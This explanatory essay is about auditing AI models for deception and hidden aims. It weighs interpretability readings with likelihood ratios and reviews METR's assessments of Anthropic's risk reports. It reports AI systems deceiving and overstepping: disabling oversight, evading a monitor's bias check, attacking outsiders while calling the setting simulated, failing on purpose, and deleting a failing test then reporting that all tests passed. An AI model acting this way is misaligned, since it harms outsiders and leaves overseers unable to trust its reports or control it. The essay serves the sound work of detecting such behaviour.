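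A guarantee could help here too. The prompt could be changed so that the user says she has already confirmed the answer is 491 but still wants the tool's result. If the model then reported 492, this would suggest that it had originally meant to give her the right answer, and that misreporting the tool's result was a side effect. If it still claimed that the tool had returned 491, we would need another explanation.

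### Lessons from signing apes

Critics think that researchers have been too quick to attribute intentions to models. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI "scheming" (the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals) with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs, and she signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Her trainers took this as evidence that she could combine signs to express new meanings.

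The psychologist Herb Terrace had hoped to get results like those of earlier researchers from his own chimpanzee, Nim. He recorded all of Nim's interactions with his trainers and counted the signs. He found that the trainers had unconsciously prompted Nim to make the right signs. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs of repeated pleading for an orange. The earlier researchers had collected impressive anecdotes without asking how often such combinations of signs would occur by chance.

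Summerfield and colleagues argue that calling a model a schemer involves several claims, each of which needs separate evidence. The model would have to have goals that conflict with what people want, pursue them without instructions, know about the conflict, and hide it. On some accounts, it must also know that it is an AI system whose training it can influence. An experiment may support one of these claims without testing the others.

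In one experiment, the prompt told a model to improve public transport and to achieve its goal "at all costs". The model then learned that its developers wanted something else, and it sometimes disabled an oversight mechanism. This shows that the model would sometimes take a harmful step towards a goal. It is weak evidence that the model had a goal of its own, because the prompt supplied the goal and told the model to put it above everything else. Running the same test without the "at all costs" instruction would show how much of the behaviour that instruction caused.

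This criticism applies only partly to the incidents of 2026, since nobody had told Mythos 5 to attack outsiders. The part about intention still applies, because investigators couldn't establish what the model believed or wanted. Summerfield and colleagues also ask researchers to avoid unwarranted mental language. The counterfactual definition of intention is a reasonable compromise, because anyone who writes that a model "intended" an outcome then has to predict what the model would do if the outcome were certain.

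### Deception detectors without sound labels

These disputes matter to anyone building a tool to detect deception, because measuring its accuracy requires some transcripts they know are deceptive and others they know are honest. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers don't yet have such transcripts for strategic deception.

Examples from animals and people illustrate different levels of deception. A stick insect deceives predators with its body and can't stop. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet and then go and play in the garden, but it may only have learned that whining opens the door. A poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to believe. We could test whether the dog is bluffing in this way or repeating a learned habit by seeing whether it changes tactics when its owner is obviously sceptical.

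The same experiment would help with the model that wrote No_macro_used=True. Researchers could tell it that the grader ignores such variables and reads the code. A model trying to create a false belief should drop the variable, and might hide the macro. One that had learned a reflex would probably keep writing the variable.

Smith and colleagues discuss a model that shows how hard these cases are to classify. It summarised loan applications for a second copy of itself, which made the decisions. The training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured groups more critically. It might have been planning to get past the monitor, or it might have acquired a reflex to write more harshly about some people. Smith and colleagues think the reflex is more likely because the training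 was so narrow, but they say that someone would have to investigate.

The labels can be wrong for two other reasons. Researchers often try to make a model deceive by giving it a fictional role, but the model may then be playing a character without trying to mislead anyone. A prompt can also change what a model believes, so a statement that contradicts its answer to another prompt may still be honest.

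Wrong labels can make a bad detector look better than a good one. Suppose researchers label 100 transcripts as deceptive, but only 40 contain strategic deception and the other 60 contain role-play. A detector that only recognised prompts for role-play would catch 60 of the 100, while one that found every case of strategic deception and nothing else would catch 40.

Smith and colleagues consider several ways around the problem and expect none to be enough alone. Researchers could look for statements that the model believes to be false, which avoids the question of intention, but they would still need to know what the model believes. They could also take labels from the chain of thought. Smith and colleagues considered this sound for the models of 2025, but Anthropic later had to withdraw a claim about belief that relied on chain-of-thought reasoning. Model organisms and naturally occurring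 cases provide more examples, but someone still has to decide what motivated the model in each. A detector trained on simple lies might also work on strategic ones, but researchers would need confirmed examples of strategic deception to test it.

A more modest approach is to label behaviour by how it changes under different experimental conditions. Instead of "deceptive", a label might record that a model makes a false statement in 80 percent of ordinary runs, but in 20 percent when its apparent goal is already certain to be met and 10 percent when the listener is plainly sceptical. Researchers can measure all three rates, which gives a detector a definite target. On Dennett's view, enough such results would establish that the model intended to deceive. A realist would accept them as evidence but would still want to find the internal state that produced the pattern and show that it was active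 before the model made the false statement.

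## How much weight should an audit give to each kind of claim?

An auditor's evidence about one model may include a searched transcript, the results of 60 reruns and an autoencoder's sentence about the model's hidden motives. Bayes' rule can be used to decide how far each of these should change the auditor's opinion. The rule applies to both anchored and unanchored claims, but the auditor can measure the two numbers it requires only for anchored ones.

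### The force of a reading

Let a reading be any output of a tool or model that bears on a claim. Its force is its likelihood ratio,

LR = P(reading | claim is true) / P(reading | claim is false).

The likelihood ratio (LR) is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate. Multiplying the odds before the reading by the LR gives the odds after it.

In an invented case, an auditor thinks there is a 10 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that a model has a hidden aim. An autoencoder's description of the model's activations then mentions such an aim. If descriptions do this for 60 percent of models with a hidden aim and 4 percent of models without one, the likelihood ratio is 15. The odds become 15 to 9, a probability of about 63 percent. If the false-alarm rate is 40 percent instead of 4, the same description has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, and the probability rises to only about 14 percent.

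When a claim has an anchor, researchers can count hits and false alarms, for instance by running the tool on models with and without a planted secret, but the resulting rates have a margin of error. If the 4 percent false-alarm rate came from 2 false alarms among 50 controls, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 13 percent, and the auditor's probability anywhere from 87 down to 34 percent. For aims that nobody planted, no models are known to have them, so the auditor has to assume both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. Using the rates from planted secrets assumes that unplanted aims are equally easy to detect.

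If an auditor can't decide whether the tool's false-alarm rate is 4 or 40 percent, the correct method is to average the two rates. This gives a false-alarm rate of 22 percent, a likelihood ratio of 2.7 and a probability of 23 percent. Averaging the probabilities that result from each rate, 63 and 14 percent, gives 38 percent, which is too high because a mention is more likely if the tool often raises false alarms, so seeing one is evidence that the false-alarm rate is high.

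### What a reading adds to the log

Both rates should be conditioned on what the auditor already knows. The weak causal clues in the CHIVE experiments had a likelihood ratio of about 1.6 (47 percent against 30 percent), enough to raise a probability from 10 percent to 15 percent. But they added almost no information beyond the transcript, so the ratio was close to 1 for an auditor who had already read it.

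A reading with a likelihood ratio of exactly 1 provides no evidence. Järviniemi and colleagues reject Mythos 5's inference from the coding assistant's instruction file for this reason, because a human maintainer who uses such assistants would explain the file equally well. Auditors can make the same mistake when a model has just written something false, because a description that mentions concealment may reflect only the false sentence.

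Searching through many readings also weakens the one that an auditor finds. An autoencoder can describe every token, so a long transcript yields thousands of descriptions. If each had an independent 4 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in 100 descriptions would be

1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰ ≈ 98 percent.

Finding one alarming description among 100 would then be almost no evidence. Karvonen and colleagues point out that real investigations can focus on unusually specific or surprising outputs, which may be more informative than the average output. That is reasonable if such outputs are rare when the claim is false, but readers can't judge this unless the auditors state how many descriptions they examined.

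### Why agreeing readings can't simply be multiplied

If two readings were independent and each had an LR of 15, together they would have an LR of 225 and raise 10 percent to 96. In general, the second reading contributes only

P(second reading | first reading, claim true) / P(second reading | first reading, claim false).

Suppose both readings come from the same activation, and the second agrees with the first 90 percent of the time when the first is right and 80 percent of the time when the first is a false alarm. The second reading then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1, and raises the auditor's probability only from 63 to 65 percent.

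Anthropic read Mythos 5's activations with both an autoencoder and the template lens, and it treats agreement between them as meaningful evidence that the activations encode a concept. This is fair because the lens only scores single words, so it can't confabulate a story as an autoencoder can. Agreement is much weaker evidence that the model privately doubted it was in a simulation. A passage about whether a system is real will probably put the concept "real" into the activations whatever the model concludes, and both tools may then detect it.

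Repeated answers from one model are also related. When Anthropic asked Mythos 5 about harm at various points in the transcript, it noted that more answers at the same points would add little precision, because they were highly correlated. A standard formula from survey statistics measures the loss. With n answers in total, m at each point, and a correlation of ρ between answers at the same point,

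effective number of answers = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With ten answers at each of 20 points and a correlation of 0.8, 200 answers are worth about 24 independent ones.

A chain of thought, the model's later answers and the verdict of a monitor that reads the chain all depend on text from the same model, which is how Mythos 5's false claim about a simulation also misled a monitor. Järviniemi and colleagues relied heavily on reasoning and answers from the models they studied. They acknowledge that it is unclear how to verify either, but say they could not have understood the incident without the chain of thought.

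Using a language model to grade transcripts introduces another shared error. Suppose a grader catches 80 percent of real admissions of harm and wrongly counts 10 percent of other answers as admissions. True admission rates of 50 and 20 percent in two conditions will then appear as 45 and 24 percent. The comparison still shows which condition produced more admissions, so Anthropic has more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in single rates. The comparison could still mislead if the grader made more mistakes in one condition than in the other.

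*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) raises the same issue about AI safety methods. Each method may fail under some conditions, so developers increasingly combine several. The combination gives much less protection if the same condition, such as a model recognising every test, makes them all fail.

### Deriving a prediction from an unanchored claim

An auditor can often test an unanchored claim indirectly, by working out what else would be true if the claim were true. The auditor should choose a consequence that a log, an experiment or a training record can confirm and that doesn't also follow from rival explanations, and write it down before checking.

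For example, when Claude replied in Russian, the autoencoder's descriptions suggested that it was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. Nobody can check that directly. But if the model had learned to do this, its training data might contain English prompts paired with Russian replies, and a search can determine whether it does. Researchers found the mistranslated examples through such a search.

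This discovery supports the original claim less if the examples were likely to turn up anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a search would find them 70 percent of the time if the description were right and 10 percent of the time if the switching had some other cause. The likelihood ratio would be 7. But large training sets contain many mistakes, so a search might find such pairs half the time even if the switching had another cause. The ratio would then be 1.4. One control would be to search for the same fault in languages the model never switched to. If the fault were equally common there, the Russian examples would be much weaker evidence.

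The data also don't show whether the model represented the user as a Russian speaker or only expected Russian text to come next. We could test this by telling the model to answer in English. If it had represented the user as a Russian speaker, it might still explain an English idiom or give prices in roubles, which an expectation of Russian text alone would not lead it to do.

The autoencoder should get only part of the credit for the diagnosis, since language models could often guess such causes without it. The final assessment should therefore give most of the weight to the training record. The autoencoder reading was still useful if it led investigators to the right part of a dataset too large to review in full.

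### How investigators rank their evidence

Karvonen and colleagues advise that causal claims based on tools that read activations "should only be treated as suggestive evidence". Ideally, researchers would verify such claims by changing the prompt or the activations. They also suggest separating what the transcript shows from what only the tool revealed. Most case studies in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models, include no comparison with what someone could learn from the transcript alone, so readers generally can't tell how much the tool contributed.

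Three of that study's four authors work at Anthropic, but the company ranked the evidence differently in an assessment of its own security incidents published the following month. There, Anthropic puts the most trust in the chain of thought and in answers to follow-up questions, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. It is less confident in interpretability tools and in rerunning edited transcripts, the kind of experiment Karvonen's team would use to verify a claim.

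Anthropic is cautious about reruns because an inserted message can't perfectly reproduce the original environment, and a rerun that starts midway may continue misconduct that was already under way. Anthropic also found that the wording of its follow-up questions changed the answers. "What's going on?" often drew a different response from "Are you connected to the real internet?" But experience with reruns doesn't establish their error rate. Anthropic also had to withdraw a claim about what Mythos 5 believed, which was based on the chain of thought, and reruns supplied much of the evidence against it.

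How an audit ranks different kinds of evidence should depend on the claim being checked. Early in the incident, Mythos 5 wrote that uploading its package to the real Python software repository would be a real attack and not acceptable, then decided that it was probably in a simulation. This text is enough to disprove the claim that the model never considered real harm, and an experiment would add little. But the text is poor evidence about whether the belief in a simulation controlled what the model did next. Even an imperfect rerun, with different evidence about whether the situation was simulated, would be a better test of that.

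When a model misbehaves after saying that its surroundings are simulated, Järviniemi and colleagues at the UK's AISI recommend still treating the misbehaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure. Mythos 5 said its surroundings were simulated while it was attacking real people, and some models say this in ordinary use.

Anthropic built a simulated copy of an exercise that had no solution within its permitted scope. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80 percent of runs, compared with roughly 30 percent for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic doubts how far the results apply to the real world.

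Whether a model's attack in a simulation it has recognised is evidence that it would attack real outsiders depends on what a harmless model would do. If a harmless model would attack simulated outsiders just as readily, the likelihood ratio is 1, so the attack is not evidence for the claim and Anthropic's caution is right. In AISI's scenarios, however, the attacks were outside the task's stated scope even if everything was simulated, so a model that respected its instructions should not have made them. GPT-6 Astra, which usually stated that its tool results were fabricated, tried to deliver harmful code in 32 percent of runs. That is evidence that it is willing to exceed instructions, but 32 percent is not a reliable estimate of the rate outside a simulation.

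The misbehaviour counts, as AISI says, but Anthropic is right not to take the rates literally. How much an audit should discount good behaviour depends instead on whether the model suspected that the test was checking its conduct.

### What METR's reviews relied on

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is an outside group that has reviewed several of Anthropic's assessments of its own models. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. METR saw redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's report.

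In March 2026, METR reviewed two versions of a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. The *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) judged that the later version generally represented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have improved it in places. The conclusions applied to specific documents, and METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version to match. METR promised an updated review if any changes materially affected its opinions.

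Clear evidence may still be insufficient, and METR's next review criticised a later report on that ground. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, rates severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has discovered as "very unlikely" in its models. Four supporting claims lead to this conclusion:

| Source of evidence | Anthropic's rating of undiscovered pervasive misalignment |
|---|---|
| Experience with earlier Anthropic models | Unlikely |
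| Experience with training designed to produce bad models | Somewhat unlikely |
| The training processes used for these models | Somewhat unlikely |
| Tests of these models' alignment | Unlikely |

The overall rating is stronger than any of the four claims, so the argument depends on the claims reinforcing one another. They can do that only to the extent that they would fail for different reasons. Experience with earlier models presumably includes alignment tests of those models. If models recognise such tests more often than Anthropic thinks, a possibility its report lists as a limitation, both the first and last claims become weaker.

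*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is METR's assessment of this argument. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was indeed low as of July 2026. They based this view mainly on the models' limited abilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

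Their conclusion therefore rests more on the models' abilities than on their goals. This is sensible because researchers can test an ability by setting a task. Failure is less conclusive than success, though, because a model might fail on purpose. Researchers also have to retest any conclusion based on limited ability for each more capable model, and Anthropic's report warns that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

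The review was relatively lightweight and used only Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though Jurkovic and colleagues say that it redacted nothing and that their conclusions did not change. METR worked from evidence that Anthropic had chosen and described, so its review is a check on the argument but not a second measurement. A separate agreement, announced in September, gives METR much wider access to investigate the incidents, including access to other transcripts and Anthropic's employees.

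### Starting an inquiry and ending one

Discounting every unanchored reading would be dangerous. A model with a hidden aim might write nothing about it and behave well in every test, so a strange description of its activations could be the only warning. Despite their own negative results, Karvonen and colleagues consider tools that produce such descriptions valuable because they give evidence about internal states that no other method can obtain.

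Missing a hidden aim may also cost much more than investigating a false alarm. Let M be the cost of missing the aim and C the cost of an inquiry that would find it. With a probability p that the aim exists, the inquiry is worthwhile if

pM > C, or equivalently p > C/M.

If M is 50 times C, the threshold for an inquiry is 2 percent. Suppose the auditor starts at 1 percent and gets the reading from the first example. If the false-alarm rate is 4 percent, the probability rises to 13 percent, well above the threshold. If the rate is 40 percent, it rises only to 1.5 percent, which is too low. If the auditor considers the two rates equally likely, it rises to 2.7 percent, which is still enough to investigate. So a reading with an unknown error rate can justify an inquiry, but not a step that costs a fifth of M, such as halting a release, because the threshold for that is 20 percent.

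Even a very weak sign can start an inquiry if the next check is easy to run. After discovering its incidents, Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Most such signs have nothing to do with misconduct. The scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2 percent. Claude reviewed those and found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. If the scan had flagged 40 percent, Claude would have had 192 million transcripts to review.

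Using a reading to reassure people requires a low rate of misses, which is harder to establish. When a tool finds nothing, the LR is

P(nothing | aim exists) / P(nothing | no aim) = (1 − hit rate) / (1 − false-alarm rate).

If a tool has a hit rate of 60 percent and a false-alarm rate of 4 percent, finding nothing lowers a 10 percent probability of a hidden aim to about 4 percent. Lowering it to 1 percent at the same false-alarm rate would require a hit rate of about 91 percent. In the auditing game without training data, agents with an autoencoder found the hidden cause in at most 15 percent of runs. With that hit rate, even a tool that never raised a false alarm would lower the probability only from 10 percent to about 9 percent. The hit rate may fall further if developers use the tool's warnings in training, since a model might learn to avoid triggering them while keeping the aim.

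Audits have missed serious problems. Anthropic's pre-release testing did not reveal misalignment as severe as Mythos 5's, because Anthropic had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. Its first search for incidents covered roughly 141,000 transcripts but missed the set that contained the fourth incident.

Models can also behave equally well for different reasons. In AISI's 100 invented scenarios, neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 5.5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider. When Opus 5.5 held back, the reasons in its chain of thought were mostly that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. GPT-5.5's were mostly practical obstacles, which suggests that it might attack where doing so was easier. Because this evidence comes from the chain of thought, it is a good reason to test GPT-5.5 where attacks are easier,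 but it isn't enough to clear Opus 5.5.

An interpretation of a model's reasoning that hasn't been checked against ground truth can be a reason to start an investigation, but auditors should not end one on that basis alone, even if the interpretation suggests an innocent explanation or shows no sign of a problem. For example, before accepting that a model saw its workaround as legitimate, auditors should confirm a prediction that follows from that claim, such as that the model stops when told the workaround is forbidden.

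### A worked audit entry

An audit should let readers recalculate its conclusions. Besides the result, each entry should record:

- what the transcript alone already suggested;
- the hit and false-alarm rates, or a note that nobody has measured them;
- how many readings the auditor examined, and whether the reported one came before or after the action;
- which readings share an activation, a model or a grader;
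- whether the finding is meant to start an inquiry or to reassure.

In an invented example, a developer told a coding agent that every test must pass. The agent deleted a failing test and reported that all tests passed. An autoencoder's description from just before the deletion mentioned hiding the failure from a reviewer. The auditor had planned to read only that description, and a judge who saw only the log up to that point did not suggest concealment.

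The auditor starts with a 10 percent probability that the agent meant to hide the failure. If it did, it should delete the test less often when it knows that the reviewer will receive a list of deletions. In fact, the warning made little difference. The auditor estimates that such a result has a 20 percent chance if the agent was hiding the failure and an 80 percent chance if it wasn't, an LR of 0.25. The description has an LR between 1.5 and 15, depending on its unknown false-alarm rate. The reruns and the description could go wrong for different reasons, so the auditor multiplies them:

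odds = (1/9) × 0.25 × (1.5 to 15) ≈ 0.04 to 0.42.

| Claim | Anchor | Check run | Result | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent deleted a failing test and reported that all tests passed | Input content (the log) | Read the log | Both confirmed | Over 99% |
| The instruction that every test must pass made deletion more likely | Counterfactual behaviour | 30 runs with the instruction and 30 without | 24 deletions with it, 5 without; a difference of 63 points (95% range: 39 to 77) | Over 99% |
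| Training rewarded the agent for deleting tests | Training record | Asked the developer to search the record | No answer yet | Not assessed |
| The agent meant to hide the failure from the reviewer | None; prediction tested instead | One autoencoder description; 30 runs with a warning that the reviewer would see deletions | Description mentioned hiding; 21 deletions with the warning, compared with 24 without | 4 to 29% |

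The auditor can report the first two claims as findings. The last one remains unresolved, because even 4 percent is above the 2 percent threshold for an inquiry. The next step is to run the autoencoder on agents that were explicitly told to delete tests, with the reviewer's knowledge. If the descriptions mention hiding for these agents too, the false-alarm rate is high and the probability belongs near the bottom of the range.
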